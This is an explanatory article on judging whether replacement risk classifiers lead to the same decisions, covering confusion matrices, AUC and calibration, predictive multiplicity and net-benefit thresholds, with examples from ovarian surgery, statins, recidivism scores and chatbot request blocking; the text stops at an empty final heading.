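# Validating AI classifiers by whether different models lead to the same decisions

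## How a risk score becomes a decision

A risk classifier is a model that scores how likely each case is to be harmful or to end badly. A case may be a patient with a tumour, a defendant awaiting trial or a request to an AI system. To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a cut-off and an intervention. The cut-off is the score at or above which the system acts, and the intervention is the action it then takes, such as an operation, a block or a review by a person. The classifier, its cut-off and its intervention together form a gate.

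People often build the parts of a gate separately. They compare prediction methods, keep the most accurate one, and only then decide what to do with its predictions. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) examines this two-step habit and quotes a warning from earlier research on bail that "good predictors do not necessarily improve decisions."

The difference between predicting and deciding matters in practice when one classifier replaces another. Suppose a hospital or company wants to replace an old classifier with a cheaper or newer one that differs in accuracy. The claim that this difference doesn't matter because both classifiers lead to the same decisions is true only for some meanings of "accuracy" and "the same decisions". Where it is true, the organization can avoid much of the re-testing.

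Kim (2026), in *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, tested whether replacing a model with one of similar accuracy changes the resulting decisions. The original model was a full-size image classifier. If its confidence in a label fell below a cut-off, the image went to a person for review; otherwise, the system accepted the label. Kim set the cut-off so that about 10% of images went to review, then replaced the model with networks that had many of their connections removed, keeping the same cut-off. Where their accuracy was close to the original's, 7% to 10% of the accept-or-review decisions still changed. That is a lot for a system that reviews only a tenth of its images, since two systems that each picked a tenth at random would disagree on just 18%. Kim notes that a changed decision is not necessarily a worse one.

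### Right and wrong actions

A gate's decision has four possible outcomes. Acting on a harmful case is a true positive, and acting on a harmless one is a false positive. Letting a harmful case through is a false negative, and letting a harmless one through is a true negative. The confusion matrix is a table that counts all four.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through a real example using ADNEX, a classifier that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Guidelines often recommend advanced surgery if the estimated risk is 10% or higher and conservative surgery if it is lower. The researchers applied that rule to the records of 894 women, so the table shows what the rule would have recommended rather than what the surgeons did.

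| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 10% or more (advanced surgery) | 414 true positives | 164 false positives | 578 |
| Score below 10% (conservative surgery) | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases the gate acts on, here 414 of 434, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it acts on, 164 of 460, or 36%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, 49%. Accuracy is the share of all cases the gate gets right, 710 of 894, or 79%.

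The base rate is easy to overlook because it isn't part of sensitivity or the false-positive rate, yet it largely determines what share of the gate's positives are real. Among these women, 72% are. If the sensitivity and false-positive rate stayed the same in a population of 10,000 where only 1% of cases are harmful, the gate would act on about 95 harmful cases and 3,530 harmless ones, so fewer than 3% of its positives would be real.

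### Ranking and calibration

The confusion matrix describes a classifier at one cut-off. Two other properties belong to the scores themselves, whatever the cut-off.

Discrimination is how well the scores rank harmful cases above harmless ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible cut-off. In medicine it is also called the C-statistic. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91 on the 894 women.

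Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% will have the disease. ADNEX did less well on calibration because it underestimated the risk on average. The women had 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted.

A model can have either property without the other:

- Divide every ADNEX score by 100, as Van Calster and colleagues suggest, and the AUC stays at 0.91, but the risks are absurd and no woman reaches the 10% cut-off.
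- Give every woman the base rate of 49% as her score, and calibration is perfect while the AUC drops to 0.5 and everyone gets advanced surgery.

The base-rate trick is standard. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) uses it to separate calibration from accuracy. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) uses it to show that calibration describes groups of patients and may give a doctor no information about the individual patient being seen.

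A classifier could recommend the same surgery as ADNEX for all 894 women in the ovarian table and still have an AUC anywhere from 0.61 to 0.98. The table contains 434 × 460 = 199,640 pairs of one malignant and one benign tumour. In 37% of these pairs, both tumours fall on the same side of the cut-off, so a classifier could reorder them without changing any operation. The remaining pairs have a fixed order, with the malignant tumour ranked higher in 61% of all pairs and the benign one in 2%.

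This helps explain the claim about the replacement classifier. If accuracy means the share of cases that the gate gets right, the claim contradicts itself, because two gates that act alike on every case are right equally often. The claim can only be true if the difference in accuracy doesn't affect decisions at the current cut-off. The difference could be in the ranking of cases on the same side of the cut-off, in calibration away from it, or in performance at another cut-off. Such differences are common. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues, 2026) reviews machine-learning models that might replace the established risk scores in heart surgery. In a comparison on more than 220,000 adults, the newer models had an AUC for death in hospital of about 0.83, against 0.82 for the older EuroSCORE II. Those two figures are not enough to tell whether any patient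 would be treated differently.

Two models with nearly equal AUCs can still lead to different decisions. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two British models of heart-disease risk with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At a 20% cut-off, one would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other would select 206 because it overestimates risk.

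Models with similar C-statistics and overall calibration can still lead to different decisions about the same patients. *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models in predicting clinical risks* (2020) compared 19 models for predicting heart disease, using the records of 3.6 million patients in England. Their C-statistics were all about 0.87 and their calibration was similar. Yet of the 223,815 patients whom the QRISK3 model put above a risk of 7.5%, 57.8% would fall below that threshold under another model. Part of this disagreement arose because some models counted patients who left the records early as free of disease, and so greatly underestimated the risk.

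### Four senses of "the same decisions"

If two gates share an intervention and face the same cases, someone who calls them equivalent might mean at least four things.

Two models are decision-equivalent if they lead to the same action on every case. Their scores can differ as long as they fall on the same side of the cut-off. In practice, people often relax this standard to the same action on all but a stated share of cases. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained the same models 100 times and found that a patient's predicted risk could change between runs without changing the decision. The decisions that did change were mostly for patients near the cut-off, where a small shift in predicted risk is enough.

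The scores can be very far apart. Humpherys and Jones describe a hypothetical patient with chest discomfort whose most likely diagnosis is acid reflux, at 52%. A tool that looks up the 30-day risk of death or cardiac arrest for reflux patients reports 0.1%. A tool that weighs all five possible diagnoses reports 5.6%, more than fifty times as much. Under a 10% cut-off, both scores lead to the patient being sent home, but under a 2% cut-off only the first does. Agreement between the tools is not evidence that either is right, because a new tool that leads to the same decisions as a bad old one repeats all of its mistakes.

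Decision equivalence guarantees the same counts of true and false positives, since identical actions produce identical confusion matrices. But models with identical confusion matrices can still disagree about many patients. For example, a second gate for the 894 women could also miss 20 malignant tumours and send 164 women with benign ones to advanced surgery, but different women in both groups. Its confusion matrix would match the one for ADNEX, yet the two gates would disagree on 368 women, or 41%.

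Milder versions of this do happen in practice. In Kim's swap, images crossed the cut-off in both directions, so the share sent to review could stay the same while the images in it changed. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained medical-image classifiers in batches of 50 that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Almost all the models within a batch were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy. The share of images on which the 50 did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one set of blood-cell models to 50% for one set of breast-ultrasound models. Any two models would disagree on a smaller share, because these figures include images on which only one of the 50 differed from the rest.

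Two models can be equivalent in the sense that they give the same expected benefit at a given threshold probability. This threshold is the true risk at which acting and not acting are equally good, given how bad each kind of mistake is. If the threshold for operating on a possible tumour is 10%, nine needless operations weigh as much as one malignant tumour properly treated. Net benefit is then the number of true positives minus one-ninth of the number of false positives, divided by the total number of cases.

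Two gates with equal counts therefore have equal net benefit at any exchange rate, but gates with different counts can also have equal net benefit at a particular rate. A stricter gate that found 404 of the malignant tumours and led to 74 needless operations would miss ten more tumours than ADNEX and spare 90 more women. At an exchange rate of nine needless operations to one missed tumour, the two gates have equal net benefit. But clinicians disagree about the right rate. The developers of the ovarian example consulted clinicians from different countries, who named thresholds from 5% to 40%. At 5% the ADNEX gate is better, and at 40% the stricter one is. A claim of equal net benefit therefore means little without the threshold probability used to calculate it.

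Two gates are outcome-equivalent if they lead to the same amount of actual harm and the same amount of actual benefit, within a stated margin. Outcome equivalence is what patients care about. Decision equivalence implies it only if the score affects the outcome solely through the action.

The assumption that a risk score affects outcomes only through the decision is mild for a gate that runs automatically and shows no one its score, but stronger when a person sees the score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) relies on this assumption in studying a risk score given to American judges before trial, but notes that the score might also influence the conditions a judge attaches to release. Two scores could then lead to the same decision to release and still produce different outcomes, because one defendant got stricter monitoring. *Designing Algorithmic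 Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) makes the same assumption in a hiring example and adds that a yes-or-no record of the decision also leaves out effort and timing.

Equal counts and equal net benefit do not imply equivalent outcomes, even when the assumption holds. Both measures give every true positive the same weight. If one gate misses 20 slow-growing tumours and the other misses 20 aggressive ones, they can have the same confusion matrix even though their patients' survival differs. Good statistics after deployment don't guarantee good outcomes either. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues showed that a model can keep its discrimination or its calibration in use and still harm patients through a self-fulfilling prophecy. The model predicts that a patient will do badly, doctors withhold treatment because of the prediction, and the patient then does badly.

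Outcome equivalence implies none of the other three. This is clearest when a drug has no effect, good or bad, because every gate that prescribes it then leads to the same outcomes, even one that decides at random. It is harder to spot when a new gate helps some patients more and others less than its predecessor did, and the gains and losses cancel in the total.

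## When two classifiers decide alike, case by case

Two classifiers are decision-equivalent if, for each case, their scores fall on the same side of the cut-off. Eight cases are enough to show how much those scores can still differ.

| Case | Truth | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | harmful | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| b | harmful | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| c | harmful | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| d | harmless | 0.6 | 0.9 |
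| e to h | harmless | below 0.5 | below 0.5 |

With the cut-off at 0.5, both models flag a, b, c and d. Both catch every harmful case and wrongly flag only one harmless case, d. Their AUCs still differ widely. Model A correctly ranks all 15 pairs of one harmful and one harmless case, for an AUC of 1.00. Model B ranks d above a, b and c, so it gets 12 pairs right and has an AUC of 0.80.

If the owner raises the cut-off to 0.65, the two models make different decisions. Model A flags a, b and c and makes no errors. Model B flags d, a and b, so it keeps the false alarm and misses a harmful case. Model A's better ranking is therefore useful only to an owner who may later change the cut-off from 0.5.

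### Moving the scores and the cut-off together

Rescaling scores does not change any decisions if it preserves their order and the cut-off is rescaled in the same way. A score reaches the old cut-off exactly when the rescaled score reaches the new one, so the gate acts on the same cases. When every ADNEX score was divided by 100, no woman reached the 10% cut-off. If the cut-off is also divided by 100, to 0.1%, the same 578 women get the recommendation for advanced surgery. Converting risks to log-odds, a scale many classifiers use internally, also leaves the decisions unchanged if the 10% cut-off is converted to about −2.2.

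The rescaling has to preserve the strict order of the scores. Rounding to whole percentages can break that order by creating ties, and it turns 9.6% into 10%, which pushes that patient over the cut-off. The cut-off also has to move with the scores. If a new model's scores run lower and the old cut-off stays, the gate acts on fewer cases, which is a calibration problem.

When two models disagree at the same numerical cut-off, the cause may be a difference in scale, a difference in order, or both. Adjusting the cut-off removes the effect of scale but not of order. No cut-off lets Model B reproduce Model A's perfect decisions, because B flags d whenever it flags anything. Matching the number of flagged cases doesn't help either. At 0.65 both models flag three cases but disagree on c and d.

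### Why disagreement gathers near the cut-off

Suppose two models' risk estimates for the same case never differ by more than five percentage points, and the cut-off for acting is 10%. If the first model's estimate is 15% or more, the second's is at least 10%, so both lead to action. If the first's is below 5%, the second's is below 10%, so neither does. The models can therefore lead to different decisions only when the first model's estimate is between 5% and 15%. The disagreement rate can't exceed the share of cases in that range, and it may be much smaller.

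Humpherys and Jones give a version of this condition for two ways of using one model's output. Their hypothetical example comes from breast imaging, where radiologists sort findings into categories of risk. A tool gives a finding a 70% chance of being in a "probably benign" category, with a cancer risk of 1%, and a 30% chance of being in a more suspicious category, with a risk of 6%. Using only the more likely category gives a risk of 1%, while weighting both by their probabilities gives 2.5%. The two methods can differ by at most 30% of the five-point gap between the categories, or 1.5 points. This is more than the one point between 1% and a cut-off of 2%, so the methods aren't guaranteed to lead to the same decision, and in this case they don't. If the tool gave the "probably benign" category a 90% chance, the methods could differ by at most half a point, and both estimates would fall below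 2%.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied a tool that prisons in Catalonia use to estimate whether a released person will reoffend. They built 78 scoring rules with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups, then applied them to 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 rules made the same prediction for nearly 70% of those people, and two rules picked at random agreed on 91% of them. The rules gave very different weights to facts such as age or education, but they disagreed mostly about people whose scores were close to the cut-off.

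Whether a score counts as "close" to the cut-off, however, depends on how much the two models' scores for the same case can differ. In the eight-case example, one model gives case d 0.6 and the other gives it 0.9, so they decide it differently at any cut-off between those values. When scores can differ that much, the band around the cut-off where the models can disagree may include most cases.

### What a low disagreement rate guarantees

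A low disagreement rate limits how much better or worse one gate can be than another. To see by how much, give each case a stake, meaning the difference in value between what happens if the gate acts and what happens if it doesn't. On a case where both gates take the same action, the outcome is the same and the difference is zero. On a discordant case, the difference is at most the stake of that case. Add these up and divide by the number of cases:

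difference in average outcome ≤ disagreement rate × largest stake in a single case

This assumes that a score affects outcomes only through the action, and that acting on one case doesn't change what happens to another. The second assumption fails if, for example, a small team reviews everything the gate flags, because each extra flag delays the other reviews.

The right-hand side is an upper bound, and the true difference may be far below it. The stricter ovarian gate from the earlier example has the same net benefit as ADNEX when a missed tumour counts as nine needless operations. If it uses the same scores with a higher cut-off, the two gates disagree on 100 of the 894 women, or 11%. The bound is then about one needless operation per woman, although the actual difference is zero.

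The bound is much less reassuring when a few cases matter far more than the rest. Suppose ten out of a million conversations with an AI system will be catastrophic if nothing stops them. Two classifiers that agree on whether to stop 99.99% of the conversations still disagree on 100. All ten catastrophic conversations could be among those 100, so one classifier might stop all ten and the other none.

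The bound still holds, but it guarantees almost nothing. If a catastrophe is a million times as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless conversation, the bound allows a difference equivalent to 0.0001 × 1,000,000, or 100, wrongful blocks per conversation. Raising agreement to 99.999% leaves ten conversations on which the gates disagree, and these could still include all ten catastrophes. Conversely, two gates could disagree on 50,000 harmless conversations and agree on all ten catastrophic ones.

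The two classifiers may disagree on catastrophic conversations in particular, because one may have learned to recognize a rare or disguised kind of harm that the other did not. The chance that the 100 discordant conversations include at least one of them could therefore be higher than the roughly one in a thousand expected from a random draw from the million. Agreement on the harmful cases is what matters here, and measuring it takes many more than ten such cases.

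The overall disagreement rate is easier to measure. Humpherys and Jones propose it as an audit figure for medical AI, defined as the probability that two ways of calculating a risk lead to different decisions at a given threshold. An auditor needs only the two sets of decisions, not the patients' outcomes. Humpherys and Jones recommend reporting the rate separately for each direction, because changing a decision from no treatment to treatment is different from the reverse. They also point out that the rate measures only how often the decision changes, and that establishing how often it is wrong requires outcome data and a judgment about how harmful each kind of error is.

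If each case has one right action, then exactly one of the two gates is wrong on every case where they disagree. A disagreement rate of 4% therefore means their error rates differ by at most four points and add up to at least 4%. The rate doesn't show which gate makes more errors, or whether the errors are trivial.

The content of the cases where two classifiers disagree can matter more than their number. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared Llama 4, a general model, with its safety-specialised relative, Llama Guard, on posts that moderators at the social network Bluesky had acted on. Llama Guard often passed insults and nudity that Llama 4 flagged, even where the platform's policy explicitly defined those categories. A single agreement percentage would not show that the disagreements were mostly in one direction and concerned particular kinds of content.

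When an organization replaces a model, some predictions may change without any gain in accuracy. Engineers call this churn, and *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that it can needlessly disrupt the systems built around the old model.

### Similar accuracy, different decisions

Comparing decisions case by case is necessary because similar accuracy guarantees low disagreement only when both classifiers are nearly always right. If each is wrong on 1% of cases, they can disagree on at most 2%, but if each is wrong on a third, they can disagree on as many as two-thirds.

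*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) gives a small example in which disagreement reaches this maximum. There are 100 cases in four groups of 25, and each of four classifiers misclassifies a different group and gets the other three right. All four are 75% accurate, and no classifier of the same simple type can do better. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, and no case gets the same prediction from all four.

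Marx and colleagues call this predictive multiplicity: a prediction problem has it if models of nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions. They start from a baseline model, usually the most accurate one available, and treat any model as a competitor if its error rate is within a chosen tolerance of the baseline's. They then define two measures:

- Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one competitor disagrees with the baseline.
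- Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that could change by replacing the baseline with a single competitor.

Ambiguity is the share of people whose results depend on which model the developer chose. Discrepancy is the highest disagreement rate that a single model swap could produce, so it is closer to what an organization needs to know before replacing a classifier. In the example with four groups, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%.

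To measure ambiguity, Marx and colleagues took each person in a dataset, searched for the most accurate simple scoring rule that would reverse that person's prediction, and checked whether its error rate stayed within the tolerance. One dataset covered 5,380 people whom an American court tool called COMPAS had assessed, and the task was to predict whether they would be arrested again. The best scoring rule was wrong on about a third of these people. With a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Across eight such datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

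These are worst cases, found by an optimizer that searched for disagreement. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 models with an ordinary method and different settings, ambiguity on the same COMPAS data fell to 10% and discrepancy to 7%. An organization that replaces a model for ordinary reasons may see figures closer to these. But finding little disagreement among a few alternatives doesn't rule out more, since the optimizer's search found models that disagreed more often.

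Lockfisch and colleagues describe a pattern from earlier research, in which two models trained independently in the same way disagree on about as many cases as each gets wrong. If that pattern holds, retraining a gate with a 2% error rate would change about 2% of its decisions, even with the same design. A replacement that changes no more decisions than retraining would is therefore hard to fault for inconsistency. The pattern is only a rule of thumb, though. Singh and Castillo started their search from scoring rules that were wrong on about 35% of test cases, yet pairs from the final set disagreed on only 9%, because the rules mostly made the same mistakes.

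Ambiguity and discrepancy, defined this way, do not capture changes in predicted risk that don't change the decision. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) construct an example in which two models, with AUCs of 0.88 and 0.89, make the same yes-or-no prediction for all 400 cases. For one of those cases, the first model predicts a risk of 9.3% and the second predicts 40%.

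Watson-Daniels and colleagues therefore redefined a conflict as a difference of at least a chosen size between two models' predicted risks. They set the threshold at 20 percentage points. They counted a model as a competitor if its training loss, a measure of how badly its predicted risks fit the data, was within 1% of the best.

| Task | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer from mammography | 35.3% | 3.6% |
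| Sleep apnea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest (COMPAS) | 51.4% | 5.4% |

In the apnea data, almost every patient's predicted risk changes by 20 points under some competing model, but no single competing model changes it that much for more than 1.2% of patients. This low discrepancy is reassuring to someone evaluating one planned replacement, but not to a patient who wonders whether the predicted risk means anything.

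Neither column shows how many decisions changed. At a treatment cut-off of 10%, a shift in predicted risk from 50% to 75% doesn't change the decision, while a shift from 9% to 11% does, even though it is too small to count as a conflict here. Predictions tended to vary most for people with predicted risks near 50%. That variation matters most when the cut-off is also near 50%, but in medicine the cut-off is often far lower.

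### Two studies of heart-disease risk

The largest comparisons of this kind concern statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs that English doctors offer when a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke reaches a set level. *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) is the comparison of 19 models described earlier. Of the patients with a risk above 7.5% on QRISK3, 57.8% would fall below that level under another model. Of the 691,664 patients at or below 7.5% on QRISK3, 13.6% would rise above it under another model.

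Individual patients' predicted risks varied widely between models. Patients with a risk of about 10% on QRISK3 had risks between 2.9% and 9.2% in one random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and between 2.4% and 7.2% in one neural network. All the models except an older one called Framingham used the same facts about each patient. Even the same algorithm gave different predictions in different software packages.

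The 19 models were not all equally good, so this result does not show that equally good models disagree about more than half of high-risk patients. Predicting ten-year risk requires knowing what happened over ten years, and most patients had moved away, died of something else or reached the end of the data before then. Only 0.45 million of the 3.66 million patients either had complete follow-up or developed the disease first. Statisticians call the others censored, and many of the machine-learning models wrongly counted them as free of disease. At a fixed cut-off of 7.5%, those models selected too few people.

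This underestimation of risk barely affected the usual summary measures. The C-statistic depends only on ranking, so it did not reveal the error. Li and colleagues found that all 19 models also had similar Brier scores, which measure the average squared error of predicted risks, although a plot of predicted against observed risk showed the underestimation clearly.

Part of the disagreement, though probably not all of it, is therefore a difference in scale that a matched cut-off could remove. When Li and colleagues left out the censored patients, the predicted risks changed in size but varied as much between models as before. The 57.8% is best read as a warning about swapping models under a fixed cut-off based on a C-statistic, and is poor evidence of how often sound models disagree.

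Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, avoided the censoring problem by using the same statistical method for every model, one that accounts for incomplete follow-up. They used the records of 3.9 million English patients and changed only what went into the model. Model A had the same predictors as QRISK2, which English doctors were using at the time. Later versions added more medical facts, the calendar year and the region, and the last, Model F, also filled in missing measurements more realistically. The C-statistic for women rose only from 0.86 to 0.87.

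Among women whose risk Model A estimated at 9–10%, the middle 95% of Model F's estimates ranged from 4.4% to 16.3%. Women near the 10% cut-off for statins were the most likely to cross it when the model changed. Of the women at 10–11% under Model A, 57% fell below the cut-off under Model F, compared with 17% of those at 14–15%. Of those at 9–10% under Model A, 29% rose above it, compared with 2% of those at 5–6%.

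In the test sample of 200,000 women and 200,000 men, Models A and F disagreed about statins for only 3% of the women and 4% of the men, so one might call them equivalent for most purposes on that sample. They disagreed about a larger share of high-risk patients when Pate and colleagues applied both to the patients registered on 1 January 2016 and scaled the result up to England. Of the 6.7 million people above the cut-off on Model A, 3.8 million (57%) fell below it on Model F, compared with 13% of the high-risk patients in the test sample.

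The main reason was that Model A did not account for the calendar year, although heart disease had been becoming less common by about 4% a year. The test sample included people whose follow-up began at any time from 1998, so the trend had little effect on many of them, whereas everyone in the 2016 population came at the end of the trend. The same two models can therefore agree closely on one set of patients and disagree widely on another, so a disagreement rate describes only the population in which it was measured.

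If the decline was real and continued, Model A was out of date and overestimated their risk, so most of those 3.8 million changes were not a choice between two equally reasonable models. The models had nearly equal C-statistics, and their large disagreement was the sign that one of them had a problem.

### Whether the choice of model is arbitrary

Even a well-chosen model can seem arbitrary to the person affected. Suppose one model turns down a loan application that an equally accurate model would approve. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) calls this a "crisis of justifiability", a phrase from earlier legal and technical work. The lender can't defend the refusal by pointing to the model's accuracy, because the other model is just as accurate.

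Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. They kept the 35 versions that were accurate enough. On about 30% of texts, including some on which human annotators had been unanimous, at least two versions disagreed about whether the text was toxic. They compare this to a judge who decides cases by flipping a coin. In their view, this is unjust even when the verdict is right, because no rule produced it, and nobody can detect the problem by examining only the model in use.

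The comparison is imperfect, as they acknowledge. A coin-flipping judge may treat two identical cases differently, while a model with a fixed seed and cut-off treats them alike, because chance enters only once, before any case arrives. The 30% figure also overstates how often two versions picked at random would disagree, as did the earlier figures for batches of 50 medical-image models.

A more basic defense of the model is that a policy with a cut-off can guarantee only a certain total of benefit and harm, not the best result for each person. If two models produce the same total, switching from one to the other helps some people and hurts others to the same extent, and nobody can say in advance who they will be. Someone who complains about the chosen model is therefore asking for a switch that would give another person an equally good reason to complain.

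This reply is strongest for people whose true risk is near the threshold probability, because they have little at stake in the decision. In the ovarian example, the threshold is 10% and the exchange rate is nine to one. For a woman with an 11% risk, the expected benefit of choosing advanced over conservative surgery is equivalent to avoiding 0.1 needless operations, compared with 3.0 for a woman with a 40% risk. If models disagree only about women near 10%, the choice between them matters little even to those women. But if one model gives a woman a 9.3% risk and another gives her 40%, at least one of them is badly wrong about patients like her, and she has good reason to object whatever the totals are.

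The reply is also weaker when the burden falls mostly on one group, because that group's results can depend more on chance than another's even when the totals are equal. In a dataset on violent rearrest, Marx and colleagues found that the choice of model could change the prediction for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people. Gomez and colleagues found conflicting predictions for 38% of texts about race, against 20% of texts that were hostile to women or to men.

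Two proposals meet the objection without giving up the model. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes that developers tell the organizations using a system how much comparable models conflict on each individual case, so that they can judge whether to rely on a particular output. Singh and Castillo go further and settle the conflict in the prisoner's favour, by giving each person the lowest risk that any of the 78 rules assigns. On the 2019 releases this policy was right 71% of the time, against 65% for single rules from the start of the search. Part of that gain arises because most people don't reoffend, and a lenient rule is right about them. But it also missed 31% of those who did reoffend, up from 17%.

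A rule for resolving doubt, like this one, has to favour one side. Criminal law favours the accused, but with statins there is no obvious side to favour, because a patient can be worse off taking a drug they don't need or going without one that would have prevented a stroke.

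## How costs set the cut-off and net benefit compares classifiers

How readily a gate should act depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out this relation for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the derivation in a few lines.

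Let B be the benefit of acting on a harmful case, compared with letting it through. Let H be the harm of acting on a harmless case, compared with leaving it alone. If a case has a true risk p, acting gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p. On average, acting is therefore worth

p × B − (1 − p) × H

The threshold probability t is the value of p at which this equals zero. Rearranging gives

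t/(1 − t) = H/B

The gate should act when the risk is at least t. Only the ratio of H to B matters, so nobody has to assign a value to either one alone.

*A Comparison of Decision Curve Analysis with Traditional Decision Analysis* (2021) uses the example of men with a raised level of PSA, a blood protein. These men may have prostate cancer, and a biopsy can find the high-grade kind that needs treatment. Having no high-grade cancer and no biopsy scores 1, a needless biopsy scores 0.95, finding a high-grade cancer scores 0.80 and missing one scores 0.35. H is therefore 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and B is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45. Their ratio is 1 to 9, so t is 10%.

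The same arithmetic works for blocking requests to a chatbot. Suppose the company counts one wrongful block as one unit of harm and estimates that blocking a real request for help with fraud prevents 19 units. Then t is 1/20, or 5%. If the company sends suspicious requests to a human reviewer instead, a harmless user suffers only a short delay, say 0.1 units. The reviewer misses some fraud, so the benefit falls to 17 units. Then t is 0.1/17.1, or about 0.6%, so the right cut-off for the same classifier is much lower for review than for blocking.

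A more effective intervention also lowers the threshold. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine a drug that prevents a tenth of heart attacks but gives 1% of the people who take it a side effect as bad as a heart attack. Treatment is worthwhile once a patient's risk of a heart attack reaches 10%. If the drug prevented a fifth of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%.

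The score and the threshold have to refer to the same event. For the first drug, the threshold is a 10% risk of a heart attack. If only half the people with some underlying disease would have a heart attack, a formula derived by Djulbegovic and colleagues gives a threshold of 20% for the probability of having the disease. A chatbot company likewise has to choose whether its score and threshold refer to the probability that a user intends fraud or the probability that someone loses money.

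### Net benefit

In the ovarian example, a threshold of 10% made each false positive count one-ninth as much as a true positive. For any threshold t, the formula is:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and N is the number of cases. Net benefit is measured in true positives per case, so a net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding seven harmful cases in every hundred cases with no false alarms.

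The net benefit formula leaves out most of a full cost analysis but ranks the options in the same order. In the 2021 biopsy example, the average score is 0.9161 if every man has a biopsy and 0.8529 if none does. Dividing the difference by 0.45, the benefit of finding one cancer, gives 0.14. The averages also imply that about 22.6% of the men had high-grade cancer. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit of a biopsy for every man is therefore 0.226 − 0.774/9, which is also 0.14.

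Suppose two gates screen the same 10,000 chatbot requests, of which 100 are harmful. Gate A blocks 90 harmful requests and 400 harmless ones, while Gate B blocks 70 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. The table gives the net benefit per 10,000 requests for each gate, with its cut-off held fixed, and for the two defaults of blocking everything and blocking nothing.

| Threshold probability | Wrongful blocks that offset one harmful request stopped | Gate A | Gate B | Block everything | Block nothing |
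|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 89.6 | 69.9 | 90.1 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | 68.9 | 64.7 | −421 | 0 |
| 6.25% | 15 | 63.3 | 63.3 | −560 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 45.6 | 58.9 | −1,000 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −310 | −30 | −9,800 | 0 |

Gate A stops 20 more harmful requests than Gate B but wrongly blocks 300 more harmless ones. They have equal net benefit when 20 = 300 × t/(1 − t), which gives t = 6.25%. Gate A is better below that threshold and Gate B is better above it. Even at the tie, running them is very different, since Gate A blocks 490 requests and Gate B blocks 170. Millard and Flach (2025), in *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts*, point out that an organization may still prefer one of two tied models for reasons outside the exchange rate, such as money.

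A classifier is worth using only if it does better than the defaults, which it can fail to do. A gate is better than blocking nothing only if the share of harmful requests among those it blocks is above t. That share, the positive predictive value, is 18% for Gate A and 41% for Gate B, so at a threshold of 50% neither is worth using. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) uses this link between positive predictive value and the threshold to make net benefit easier to explain to doctors.

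Similarly, a gate is better than blocking everything only if the share of harmful requests among those it lets through is below the threshold t. Gate A lets through 9,510 requests, of which 10 (0.105%) are harmful, so blocking everything is better than using Gate A at a threshold of 0.1%.

Accuracy doesn't show any of this because it weighs both kinds of error equally. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that ranking gates by accuracy is the same as ranking them by net benefit at a threshold of 50%. In the example, Gate A is 95.9% accurate, Gate B is 98.7% accurate, and blocking nothing is 99% accurate, so someone who chose by accuracy would block nothing.

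Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning, fairness and health. At two of the three, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy, which doesn't include costs. The AUC, the most common measure at the health conference, doesn't include them either.

### Reading a decision curve

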